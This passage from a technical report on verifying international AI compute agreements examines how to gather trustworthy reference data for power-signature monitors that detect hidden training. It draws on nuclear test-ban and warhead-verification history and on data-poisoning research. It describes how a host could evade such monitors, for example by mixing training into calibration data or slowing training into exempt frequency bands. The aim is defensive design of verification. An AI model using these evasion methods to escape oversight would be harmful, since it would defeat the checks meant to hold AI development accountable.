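| Prefill (permitted) | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two co-location runs with pauses | 100% | 100% |
| Unthrottled co-location run | 0% | 100% |

The first version raised almost no alarms on the host's prefill but missed the hidden run closest to permitted work. The second detected that run but also raised an alarm on every window of prefill. The verifier could not have told from the original recordings which of these failures to expect.

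Both forests had passed a preliminary test, in which Kimpson required them to flag at least 80% of undisguised training and no more than 20% of permitted work. The second forest flagged every window of prefill, but that was only 16.7% of permitted work, because there were 170 windows of prefill and 850 of decode. A verifier who looked only at the average would have approved this monitor.

It is odd that prefill is the problem, since all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings were prefill-like. Their disguised recordings mix training updates with this kind of inference, so a forest fitted to them may treat much of what surrounds an update as a sign of training. The difference could also arise because Kimpson's model was far smaller than any of theirs. Kimpson did not test these explanations separately.

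Differences in equipment might explain some of the failure. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 50 times as fast, and when Kimpson reduced their recordings to the slower rate, accuracy on their own data fell from 97% to 91%. But Kimpson also made 300 new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same chip and probe as in the rest of the experiment. A classifier fitted to these recordings flagged 0.6% of the unthrottled run and all of the permitted prefill.

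That result matters for the choice of source because the chip and the probe were unchanged, while the workload design and the recording session differed. Kimpson had also set the threshold using local recordings of permitted work on the monitored chip, but this did not correct a classifier fitted to the wrong examples. When Kimpson fitted the same kind of classifier to local recordings that included the declared prefill, it flagged only 4% of prefill and caught all of the unthrottled run.

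These figures are evidence against using public datasets to describe a host's permitted work. They are much weaker evidence against Baker and colleagues' plan, in which the verifier would run the host's actual code. Testing that plan directly would mean fitting a detector to that code on one chip, then trying the detector on another chip of the same model at a different site. Neither Kimpson nor the two classifier studies ran this test.

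Such a test would need several recording sessions on each machine. In a small exploratory check, Kimpson fitted a reference to four minutes of a decode run and found that it flagged 11% of the rest of that run but 29% of decode recorded on other days with the same chip and workload. A verifier that compared one session in its own cluster with one at the host's site could easily mistake ordinary variation between days for a difference between machines, or for cheating.

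### Calibration under the nuclear test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had to choose between similar sources of calibration data when they limited nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. Each side planned to estimate the other's yields (the energy its explosions released) mainly from seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general relation between the magnitude of the waves, M, and the yield, q:

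M = A + B log q + b

The constants A and B come from past tests of known yield. The last term, b, is the *bias correction*, which adjusts for the rock beneath a particular test site.

The United States had published enough explosive yields to estimate accurately how seismic magnitude relates to yield in Nevada (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). But the hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the cooler rock under the Soviet sites does, so a Soviet explosion would look larger than an American one of the same yield.

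An American test had already shown how large such an error could be. In 1965, the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an island in Alaska. The formula based on Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true figure. Because b is added to a logarithm, an error in b multiplies every estimate for a site by the same factor. If a Soviet site had differed from Nevada as much as the Alaskan one did, a lawful explosion of 40 kilotons would have appeared to be at the limit.

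Under the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the host was to supply the calibration data. Each side would give the yield, date, time, depth and location of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, and describe the rock, including its density, porosity and water content. The yields had to be as near as possible to 150 kilotons and no lower than 15. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House document from 1976, the tests could be past or new, so a state could in effect supply the data from its archive.

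The danger in declared yields follows from the formula. The verifier works out b from the magnitude of a calibration test and the yield that the host declares for it. If the declared yield is false, the verifier's later estimates for that site become

estimated yield = true yield × (declared calibration yield ÷ true calibration yield).

Suppose a state declares 150 kilotons for a calibration test that was actually 300. The verifier concludes that the local rock carries seismic waves unusually well and halves all its later estimates, so another 300-kiloton explosion appears lawful. Asking for two tests does not solve this, because the state can understate both yields by the same factor and the results will still be consistent. The description of the rock offers a partial check, but the same state supplies it. Including training workloads in the data used to set a compute monitor's threshold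 does similar damage, because in both cases the verifier learns to treat a violation as lawful.

The protocol tied the data exchange to ratification, which the United States put off. Van der Vink and Paine report that the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988, more than 12 years after the treaty's limit took effect. Meanwhile, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine, who are highly critical of how the government handled the issue, dispute the accusation. With the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but all of them were within the scatter expected if none had.

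In the meantime, a third party did some calibration. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists then set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. Outside researchers could interpret these signals without relying on a declared nuclear yield, although one of the explosions was only 0.01 kilotons, far below the range the protocol required.

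The two governments went further in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiments let each country's experts assess the other's methods of measuring yield, and their success led to ratification in December 1990. Each side now had a yield it had measured itself, so calibration no longer had to depend entirely on what the host reported. The experiments could not settle the whole political dispute, which van der Vink and Paine believe was less about measurement than about whether the United States wanted to restrict testing at all.

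Experience with the test ban supports recording at the host's site with the verifier's own instruments. Data from Nevada were accurate for Nevada and free from Soviet influence, but badly wrong for other sites. The case also suggests that an AI agreement should require calibration before it starts, so that a dispute over ratification cannot leave the verifier without it for years. The comparison has limits, because a good calibration lasts at a test site, where the rock hardly changes, but a data centre may replace its models within months.

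### Matching the source to the purpose

The best data for fitting an anomaly detector are inspectors' recordings of the host's declared work, made on the host's chips over several days. If a state will not admit inspectors, recordings of the same code running in a trusted cluster are the natural substitute, but someone should first measure how well they transfer to the host's chips. Public datasets cannot define what is normal for a particular host, but they can supply examples of training and disguised training, which the host's permitted work lacks. The verifier can use these examples to fit a separate classifier or to choose test runs.

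A verifier needs the strictest control over the data used to set thresholds, but it needs relatively little of that data. Kimpson's threshold set lasted only 28 minutes, so a verifier could reserve its most intrusive supervision for these recordings, provided it can establish what the machine is running. A host's archive is unsuitable for setting thresholds, however complete it seems. Where physics gives a firm limit, as with traffic between groups of chips, the verifier can use that limit alongside the recorded threshold.

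The remaining sources are useful for cross-checking. A verifier could calculate one threshold from recordings at the site and another from its own cluster, then investigate if the first were higher by more than normal variation, which was wide in Kimpson's data. The cluster could also help test the host's energy figures, if chips of the same model use similar energy per operation. The verifier could run the finished monitor over an archive to find workloads that the host forgot to declare or that inspectors never saw, since these would stand out.

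## Recording permitted work at the host's site

Recordings from the host's own chips match its permitted work better than any other data, but they help only if the verifier knows what the chips were doing at the time. A *witnessed recording* is reference data recorded while the verifier can establish what the machine is running. Kimpson's experiment needed no witnesses because Kimpson ran all the work. Kimpson concludes that a real verifier needs recordings "during which the operator cannot train", because even a little training in the reference data can leave the monitor unable to detect training.

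No published proposal sets out a full procedure for this, though several contain parts of one. The table lists those parts in the order they would be carried out and marks the steps that go beyond the source proposals.

| Step | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The host lists every permitted workload | Anything off the list then counts as an anomaly | Kimpson |
| Inspectors review the code for each workload | The recordings get true labels | Scher and Thiergart |
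| The verifier installs a sealed sensor that it owns | The host cannot alter the readings | Baker and colleagues |
| The verifier picks machines and times at random | The host cannot prepare a special machine or hour | Baker and colleagues suggest random timing for routine measurement; its use in calibration is an extrapolation |
| Inspectors exclude other jobs during the recording | Hidden training stays out of the reference data | Kimpson states the need; the methods are extrapolations |
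| Inspectors record on several days | Readings of the same work differ between days | Kimpson |
| Both sides keep hashed copies | Neither can change the data later | An extrapolation from work on warhead declarations |

### Listing the permitted work

Anomaly detection is difficult when normal behaviour is open-ended, so Kimpson proposes an agreement that requires the host to declare every workload. An honest host has good reason to comply, because work missing from the reference data usually sets off alarms. When Kimpson's detector was fitted on data that included prefill, it flagged only one prefill window in 170, although these were the same windows it had been fitted on. One detector could accept decode, prefill and idle together, so declaring more workloads means more recording but not a separate monitor for each.

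The host's own staff could help check that the list of workloads is complete. For whistleblower programmes, Baker and colleagues suggest that employees read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The host's engineers could read the list of workloads in the same way and report any job they knew was missing.

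Someone also has to decide how narrow each entry should be. One example from Scher and Thiergart specifies Meta's Llama 3 70B in 8-bit number format on a cluster of 128 H100 chips. They do not know whether the same model on 16 chips would have a similar signature. They expect a large fraction of AI chips to serve a fairly small number of workload types, which would keep the list manageable.

A host that plans to cheat would want a long, loosely worded list of permitted work. Every workload the verifier accepts as normal lowers the monitor's scores for similar work, which gives the host more ways to disguise hidden work. Kimpson recorded a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, and the monitor flagged all of it. If a host persuaded the verifier to permit such a run, perhaps as a hardware test, the fit set would contain a workload physically very close to training.

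The agreement itself may cause the same problem. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would leave small training runs unrestricted, so a host could lawfully declare them. Once these runs are in the fit set, they can hide other training of the same kind, because the detector cannot distinguish a small run from part of a large one. Kimpson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty at the facility meter, where permitted training produces the same kind of rhythm as prohibited training. Judging the size of a run there would require a separate measure of total energy, which would only weakly constrain a determined cheat.

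One option is to confine permitted training to designated machines with their own baseline and stricter checks. The baseline for all other machines would then contain no training. The host would lose some flexibility, since it could no longer use spare serving capacity for small experiments.

### Signals the verifier agrees to ignore

Exemptions create a more specific version of the same weakness. The facility-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated looks for a steady rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second), which permitted equipment can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues mention repetitive non-AI computing, requests that arrive at regular intervals, and oscillating control systems. Servers that only do prefill under steady load may also produce a rhythm, as may bulk evaluation of a model. On a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, the researchers measured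 a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's own power management.

Gravitational-wave astronomers have a similar problem with their instruments, and they discard any candidate signal that matches an entry in a catalogue of known interference. A verifier could keep such a catalogue for each facility. Kimpson and colleagues point out two differences from astronomy: the verifier would need access to the facility's hardware to compile the catalogue, and a host who knew its contents could shift the rhythm of its training into a frequency band that the catalogue exempts.

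In the simulation, fine-tuning steps repeat 0.3 to 0.7 times a second. Exempting just the A100's power-management rhythm would hide about a third of that range from the monitor. Steps in new training runs repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, just outside the exemption, but a host could slow them to fall within it.

Keeping the catalogue secret would help only a little, since the host's engineers know their own equipment. It may be better to limit each exemption by signal strength as well as frequency. Kimpson and colleagues expect the power-management signals of separate chips to drift in and out of step, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of chips. The signal from synchronised training grows in direct proportion to the number of chips. Across 10,000 chips, the power-management signal would be about 100 times as strong as on one chip, and the training signal 10,000 times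 as strong. A signal at an exempt frequency should therefore raise an alarm if it is far stronger than expected. This limit would be less useful for exempt inference, which can also be synchronised across many machines.

### Establishing what the machine is running

Code review gives correct labels only if the reviewed code is the code that runs. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access inspectors would need to be sure of that. The host could also run another program alongside the reviewed one.

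Scher and Thiergart describe a method for checking that a model under evaluation is the one its developer deploys, which could also work here. A protected area of the chip computes a hash of the code and weights it is running and signs it with a key stored in the chip. The inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of the code under review. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a state from forging the result.

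Re-execution avoids relying on the host's chip. The inspectors save a random sample of the inputs and outputs during the recording, and the verifier later repeats the sampled computations on hardware it controls. The outputs will match exactly only if both runs use the same random choices, group the requests in the same way and round numbers identically. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to an exact match for inference and consider all of them solvable.

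Matching outputs would show that the declared work took place, but they would not rule out training at the same time. In Kimpson's unthrottled run, one chip did both. Disconnecting the machine from the network would stop it from joining a larger training run, but the host could still contaminate the recording by training on that machine alone.

Speed is a more useful clue. Baker and colleagues note that declared work will seem unnecessarily slow if hidden work is taking up part of the chip. Inspectors could ask the host to run each workload at full speed, then compare its output rate with that of the same code on a similar chip elsewhere. They should record the rate in every five-second window, because an average over the session could miss a short interruption. Ninety seconds of hidden training during a half-hour recording of serving would reduce total output by only 5%, which might pass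 as ordinary variation, but the window-by-window record would show that serving stopped for 18 windows in a row.

An idle chip produces no output to count, but it draws very little current, so an inspector could spot hidden training from the size of the current alone. Kimpson's detector cannot do this because it ignores the size of the current.

These checks would be much weaker if the host could mix small amounts of training into permitted serving, or if its serving speed naturally varied a lot. No one has tested them against a host trying to contaminate a recording.

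### A sensor both sides can accept

The verifier has to own the sensor, but the host will worry that it is a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open design, perhaps one that they develop together. The host could watch the devices being built, scan them, and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. It could also restrict what they transmit. The verifier would use suppliers it trusts, put each sensor in an enclosure that would reveal tampering, and then inspect a random sample of the enclosures.

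The seal protects only what the sensor measures. Kimpson's probe, clamped around the chip's auxiliary power cables, missed the current that the chip drew through its server slot. That was acceptable in an experiment with a cooperative operator, but a treaty sensor should cover every supply path. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

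### Choosing the machines and times

If inspectors announce that they will record a particular machine on Tuesday morning, the host only has to corrupt that machine then. Baker and colleagues suggest taking routine measurements either very often or at random times, so that the host cannot change its behaviour just beforehand. Random selection could help even more in calibration than in routine measurement.

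Suppose the verifier needs 360 five-second windows, or half an hour of data, to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it records them in one session, the host can defeat the threshold by training during 18 of those windows, or 90 seconds. If sealed sensors instead record for a month and the verifier then draws its 360 windows at random, the host would have to train for 5% of the month, or 36 hours, on every machine the verifier might choose to have a roughly even chance of getting 18 windows of training into the sample. If it trained for only 2% of the month, it would succeed in fewer than one in 2,000 draws.

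The verifier still has to know what was running in the windows it draws, but inspectors cannot watch every machine for a month. Scher and Thiergart describe a tool that could help, called *cryptographic escrow*, in which the host commits to a complete encrypted record at the start and later reveals only selected parts. Here, the host would commit to a log of its work as the month went on, before knowing which windows the verifier would draw. It would then open the log for those windows, and the verifier would re-run some of the work.

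A committed log can still be false, so this method does not replace inspectors. The verifier could reasonably combine the two by having inspectors arrive at short notice, choose machines already serving users and record them on the spot. The verifier could then compare these recordings with windows drawn from the rest of the month. A difference would suggest that the host behaved unusually while the inspectors were there.

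### Why one session is not enough

Readings of the same work can change from day to day even when nobody cheats. In Kimpson's four-minute test, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of the run that supplied its reference and 29% of decode from other days. Both figures are averages over three runs, each from a different day, and each reference contained only ten windows.

Changes in the recording procedure do not fully explain the difference. Two of the runs followed the same protocol two days apart, and a reference from either one flagged 22% of the other. At that rate, a verifier would face constant false alarms or have to loosen the monitor.

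The test also used a different flagging rule from the main experiment, so the percentages do not predict how a full monitor would behave. Kimpson's main detector did much better with more data. The data used to fit it included two decode runs, and the data used to set its threshold included a third, all from different days. Across those three runs and two others, it flagged only 5 of 850 windows, the first window of each run. This suggests that inspectors should record starts and stops as well as steady operation.

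Idle time was less consistent. The main detector flagged 9% of the idle windows in its threshold set but only 0.1% of those from the day before. A verifier who recorded idle time on only one of those days would have misjudged how much it varies.

Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions but does not say how many. All the recordings came from one chip over five days, which is too little to show how a facility changes with the seasons or with demand. A sensible plan would at least cover busy and quiet hours, hot and cool weather if time allows, and several machines of each type. The verifier would need to repeat part of this work after major changes at the facility.

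Besides taking more of the inspectors' time, extra sessions have the drawback of broadening the baseline. A host could exaggerate the variation by running its permitted work erratically while inspectors are present. The random sample from ordinary operation would help here too, because keeping up erratic work for a month is expensive.

### Keeping the recordings unchanged

After a recording session, the two sides should each compute a hash of the data and exchange the hashes before anyone fits a monitor. If a dispute arises later, they can hash the stored file again to check whether it has changed. The files are small enough to keep, since Kimpson's probe produces about 1.4 gigabytes an hour for each chip, and a typical hash is 32 bytes.

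*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for warhead declarations. It combines SHA, an American family of hash functions, with GOST, a Russian one, to make the result more secure and to satisfy both governments. Neither side would then have to depend entirely on an algorithm the other designed.

If the host will not let detailed recordings leave the building, the verifier could take away only a hash of them and fit the monitor on site, with both sides watching. The verifier would then be able to detect later changes to the data, but not corruption that occurred before the recordings were hashed.

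### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. To check whether a closed container holds a real warhead, they can compare its radiation, usually gamma rays, with a *template*, a measurement of a reference warhead. The comparison may need very little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system called TRIS that uses just 16 numbers. Pantex, a US weapons plant, has used an earlier version since 1994 to identify plutonium components in containers.

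Kimpson compares the reference data for a compute monitor to such a template, citing Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). Yan and Glaser call proving that the reference item is authentic the most fundamental challenge of the approach. A related paper, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explains this difficulty in more detail. If a state supplies a fake as the reference, other fakes of the same design will pass inspection, and the state could dismantle those and keep its real warheads.

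They propose picking the reference, or "golden warhead", at random from the weapons that the state has declared as deployed on missiles or held in its arsenal. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes because it depends on its deployed weapons. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* suggests visiting a deployment site at short notice, choosing warheads at random and moving them in tagged, sealed containers. The main drawback is the access this requires. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) rates direct confirmation of warheads as giving the highest confidence in a declaration, but also as highly intrusive.

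From then on, the inspectors need a *chain of custody*. *Warhead Monitoring* (Rhoades and DeLand, 2011) defines this as monitoring and maintaining an item's status, security and authenticity. The chain can only preserve what the inspectors established at the start, so it won't reveal that the first item was a fake. Warheads also move between missiles, storage and maintenance, and someone could substitute another item during any move.

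The template also needs protection between inspections, both from tampering and, because it contains design secrets, from exposure. Yan and Glaser describe an American system that keeps its software and sensitive data in an enclosure that reveals tampering. The two sides could store a template in such an enclosure, each with its own seal, so that neither could open it unnoticed. They would still have to trust the *information barrier*, the equipment that makes the secret comparison and shows the inspector only the result. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security considers it extremely difficult to prove to both sides that such equipment is sound.

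A server answering users' requests is the closest equivalent to a deployed warhead, and sealed sensors and hashed copies correspond roughly to custody and joint storage. But random selection gives weaker protection for computing, because a state gains a better model by secretly training on its servers, while putting a fake warhead on a missile means giving up a real weapon. The verifier therefore cannot assume that a machine found in ordinary use is doing permitted work.

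Warheads of one type are also much alike and change little, so one template can serve for many. Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit this situation best. A data centre may run many workloads, each with a different signature, and replace them within months, and every replacement needs another authentic reference.

The AI verifier has an advantage over nuclear inspectors, who cannot build a copy of the other side's warhead to check the template. The verifier can buy the same type of chip and, if the host shares the code in a secure cluster, run the permitted work itself.

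### If the state refuses to show its code

The strongest practical objection to witnessed recording is that no state would let a rival's inspectors read the code of its best models. Nuclear history makes this a serious concern. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia wanted to confirm that plutonium bound for storage at Mayak, in Russia, had come from weapons. Yan and Glaser write that unresolved worries about the secrets in templates helped shift research towards *attributes*, general properties such as the presence and mass of plutonium. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms, so inspectors could not verify whether the material had come from warheads.

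Scher and Thiergart suggest recording the model while it answers harmless questions. This would protect users' data and national security work, though inspectors would still see the code. The protection might end after an alarm, since Scher and Thiergart accept that an investigation could require more sensitive data.

Their argument that inspectors living on site would soon know only outdated secrets is weaker if the agreement succeeds in slowing the development of new models. Secrets would then take longer to become obsolete, so inspectors might have to stay isolated for longer. If models keep changing quickly, the host will have to admit inspectors more often, because each new type of workload needs another code review.

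Other arrangements would let fewer people see the code. Scher and Thiergart mention using a neutral party. Baker and colleagues propose a supervised computer for whistleblowers, which could also be used here. The host's own engineers would read the code on it and confirm what it does, and the verifier would take away only a hash to compare with the host's other declarations. This relies on engineers being willing to contradict their government, and in some states they may not be. A trusted cluster could run the code without any inspector reading it, but the two sides would have to build and secure the cluster first.

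If a state rejects all of these, the verifier could fall back on limits that require no code access, such as Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap on traffic between groups of chips. Inspectors can check the network equipment and cameras without knowing anything about the model. The host would keep its secrets but might have to give up some permitted uses, such as generating video.

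## Screening recordings that inspectors did not witness

Inspectors can watch a few machines for a few days, while the host may hold months of recordings that cover quiet nights, busy seasons and rare jobs. A verifier would like to use these recordings, because a monitor fitted without a rare permitted job will raise an alarm when that job next runs. But if the host made the recordings alone, some of them may show training that the host has labeled as something else. Statisticians and security researchers have several methods for learning from data that may be partly false, but most of them need the honest data to outnumber the false data, which an archive doesn't guarantee.

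### How much corruption an estimate can survive

The standard way to analyse the problem is the *contamination model*, in which an honest process produces most of the readings and an adversary freely chooses the values of the remaining share, ε. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also let the adversary see the honest data and know exactly how the analyst will process them, because they consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy. That seems right for a treaty, where the host will probably know how the monitor works. However, their adversary can only add data, while a host can also leave recordings out.

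An estimate's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data an adversary must control to push the estimate as far as it wants. Take ten power readings from permitted work: 491, 494, 496, 498, 499, 501, 502, 504, 506 and 509 watts. Their mean and median are both 500. Now suppose the host replaces the lowest readings with false ones of 1,091 watts:

| Readings replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
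| None | 500 W | 500 W |
| 1 | 560 W | 501.5 W |
| 4 | 738.5 W | 507.5 W |
| 5 | 797.7 W | 800 W |

One false reading can move the mean by any amount, however many honest readings there are, so the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero as the data set grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, because it stays within the range of the honest readings until the host controls half the data. No sensible estimate of the centre can do better, since beyond that most readings are false.

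A high breakdown point rules out unlimited errors, but a host might need only a small shift, and four false readings still moved the median by 7.5 watts. An alarm threshold also tolerates a much smaller share of false readings than a median does. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the level that 5% of the readings exceed, so its breakdown point is 5%. This is why so little training in Kimpson's threshold set was enough. A verifier could raise the breakdown point to 50% by using the median score as the threshold, but the monitor would then flag half of all permitted work.

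### Trimming outliers

The simplest screen removes outliers before the verifier fits the monitor. The verifier computes a summary of all the data, scores each recording by its distance from that summary, and discards the highest-scoring few per cent. The reasoning is that corrupted data must differ from honest data to do any damage.

The first step is vulnerable because the corrupted data help determine the summary. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on a program that learned to tell handwritten ones from sevens, adding bad examples equal to 30% of the clean ones. When the screen used the true centre of each class, which a real defender would not know, they proved that no attack of the kind they studied would push the error rate above about 7%. An attack raised the error rate to 40% when the screen instead used centres calculated from the corrupted data. A verifier should therefore base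 its screening rule on data the host did not supply.

Even a rule based on the true centres sometimes failed. When the program had to judge whether film reviews were favourable, Steinhardt and colleagues raised its error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% bad data. They attribute the failure to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more options.

A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common trimming rules in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, each of which discarded 5% of the data. Two rules scored each point by its position relative to the class centres. The others used how badly a first model fitted the point, how far it lay outside the data's main directions of variation, and its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Attacks designed to evade these rules, again using 3% bad data, still raised a spam filter's error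 from 3% to 24% and the film-review program's from 12% to 29%.

Older attacks that ignored screening failed against the same rules. A screen can therefore catch all the careless corruption it is tested on and still fail against a competent adversary. Koh and colleagues explain that outlier detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as sensor noise, but an attacker can coordinate bad data so that no single item stands out. Their programs sorted items into two classes, so the percentages do not carry over to an anomaly detector fitted only to permitted work. Their explanation probably still applies, because training repeats the same step and naturally produces windows that resemble one another.

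Trimming the threshold set achieves even less, because it has the same effect as choosing a higher false-alarm rate at the start. Suppose the verifier discards the top 5% of scores and then sets the threshold so that 5% of the remaining scores exceed it. The threshold then lies below 9.75% of the original scores. For Kimpson's 340 windows, the training needed to defeat the threshold rises from 18 windows to 37, but the nominal false-alarm rate on honest data also rises, from 5% to 9.75%.

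### Voting among slices of time

Another method relies on timing. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, observed that an attack on a computer network usually lasts a short time, so it should contaminate only a small part of a long recording. They used 500 hours of traffic from three servers and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and fit a separate small model of normal traffic to each, which gives 100 models.
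2. Have every model label each packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal.
3. Discard the packets that more than a chosen share of the models, V, label abnormal.
4. Fit the final detector to the packets that remain, and test it on the last 100 hours.

Without the vote, one of their two detectors caught none of the attacks, because similar attacks were already in its training data. With it, the detector caught all of them on all three servers and flagged at most 0.34% of normal packets. The other detector improved less, from 0%, 40% and 64% on the three servers to 77%, 61% and 87%. These results are for the best settings of V, which the researchers found by checking how well the detectors caught known attacks.

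Cretu and colleagues then deliberately violated their own assumption by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector. The detector caught between 29% and 38% of all attack packets, down from 100%. False alarms stayed level on two servers and fell slightly on the third, so they would not have revealed the failure.

With V at 35%, the vote removes a kind of activity only if more than 35% of the models label it abnormal, so anything that at least 65% of them label normal survives, whether or not it is permitted. The vote separates regular activity from irregular activity, and a host that operates the machines around the clock decides which activity is regular. The same rule would penalise an honest data centre that runs a six-hour job every night. The job falls into only two or three of the day's eight slices, so if it looks unlike the other work, most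 models will label it abnormal and the vote will discard it. The final monitor would then raise an alarm every night.

Cretu and colleagues proposed that separate sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would struggle to contaminate all of them at once. This requires sites that the adversary does not control, but the inspected state controls all of its own data centres. Rival states may be reluctant to share recordings, or may run quite different workloads.

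### Testing what each recording does to the monitor

A verifier can also judge a recording by its effect on the monitor instead of by how it looks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed such a test for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They drew 20 messages to train a filter and 50 to check it, trained the filter with and without the suspect message, and counted how many more mistakes it made with that message included. They averaged this increase over five random draws and rejected the message if the average was large.

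The test caught every message in an attack that filled emails with a whole dictionary of words to make the filter block legitimate mail, and it wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against attacks that aimed to block one particular future email, because the damage did not show up in the 50 messages used for checking.

For a compute monitor, the damage that matters is a failure to detect training, so the checking data would have to include known training runs as well as permitted work. Kimpson's results suggest that a check with full fine-tuning would have exposed the 50 windows of training in the fit set, but a check with only LoRA would have found nothing wrong. The test therefore protects the verifier only against losing the ability to detect the kinds of training it includes.

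The verifier would also have to test recordings in batches. Nelson and colleagues added one very long email to a training set of 20, where it could have a large effect. But one five-second window among Kimpson's 680 would barely change the detector, even if it belonged to a group of 50 that together disabled it. Whole recording sessions would be a natural batch, although a host could spread corrupted windows over many sessions.

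### Choosing a detector that tolerates corruption

A verifier might use a detector that bad data hardly affect, instead of trying to remove the bad data. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tested six deep-learning detectors of network attacks and found that they performed significantly worse when attack traffic entered the training data. They reduced the loss in performance by modifying an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, so that normal data cluster tightly around a centre the network learns.

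The water-treatment tests by Ozbek and colleagues, published in August 2026, are the broadest recent comparison for industrial equipment. Besides adding randomly chosen attack recordings to the fitting data, they also tried adding the attack recordings closest to the average of normal operation, and adding noise to normal readings. The table gives each detector's F1 score on clean data and its largest drop under any of the 12 combinations of method and amount.

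| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Histogram | How rare each value is, one feature at a time | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Principal components | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.07 |
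| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from large clusters | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing it | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a stretch of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to its fifth neighbour | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with its neighbours' | 0.88 | 0.66 |
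| Angle-based | Spread of angles to its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The detectors that held up best summarise the whole data set, so a few bad readings have little effect. The three that failed worst compare each reading with its closest neighbours, and a small group of attack recordings in the fitting data gives later attacks close neighbours. Trimming by nearest neighbours, one of the five rules that Koh and colleagues defeated, has the same weakness.

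Noise in normal readings did little harm to any detector. In small amounts, attack recordings close to the normal average often did less damage than random ones, but at 10% they severely damaged some neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues conclude that principal components and the support vector machine offered the best balance of accuracy, stability and computational demands.

Choosing a treaty monitor from this table would be a mistake. No adversary tailored the corruption to a particular detector, and Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on principal components. They also set their thresholds using clean data, so the results apply only to a verifier that has already secured clean data for that purpose.

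*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, another recent benchmark, which Donné, Davis and colleagues presented at a European engineering conference in 2026, compared methods that reduce the influence of suspicious data during fitting. Some of the methods repeatedly removed or down-weighted the readings that the current model fitted worst. Another compared how well a model fitted a reading with and without that reading in its training data. The methods could improve on ordinary detectors, most clearly on time-series recordings, which included data from 28 server machines. However, the gain varied widely between data sets, and the methods needed much more computation. The bad data came from faults and wear, which do not change in response to screening.

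### Why no test on the host's data alone is enough

Better methods might close some of these gaps, but no screening method can distinguish an honest facility from a cheating one if their recordings are identical. Suppose two facilities each send the verifier a month of recordings. The honest one runs an unusual hardware test that carries out the steps of training and throws away the results. The other performs the same steps, keeps the results and labels the recordings as a hardware test. If the two sets of recordings are identical, any method must accept both facilities or reject both, so it will either miss the cheating or reject the honest facility.

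The argument also holds when the recordings vary by chance. Let r₁ be the probability that a test rejects the honest facility's data and r₂ the probability that it rejects the cheating facility's. Then

r₂ − r₁ ≤ d,

where d is the *total variation distance* between the two facilities' data, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any possible outcome. When both produce recordings with the same distribution, d is zero. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest facilities of this type will then catch at most 5% of the matching cheats, whatever algorithm it uses.

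In the contamination model, the verifier avoids this problem by assuming that ε is below some limit. The verifier has no basis for that assumption when the host recorded, labelled and selected the archive, because ε could be anything up to 100%. Even at 50%, if the real and false data have the same shape and differ only in their average, nobody can tell which half is real (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016, *Learning from Untrusted Data*).

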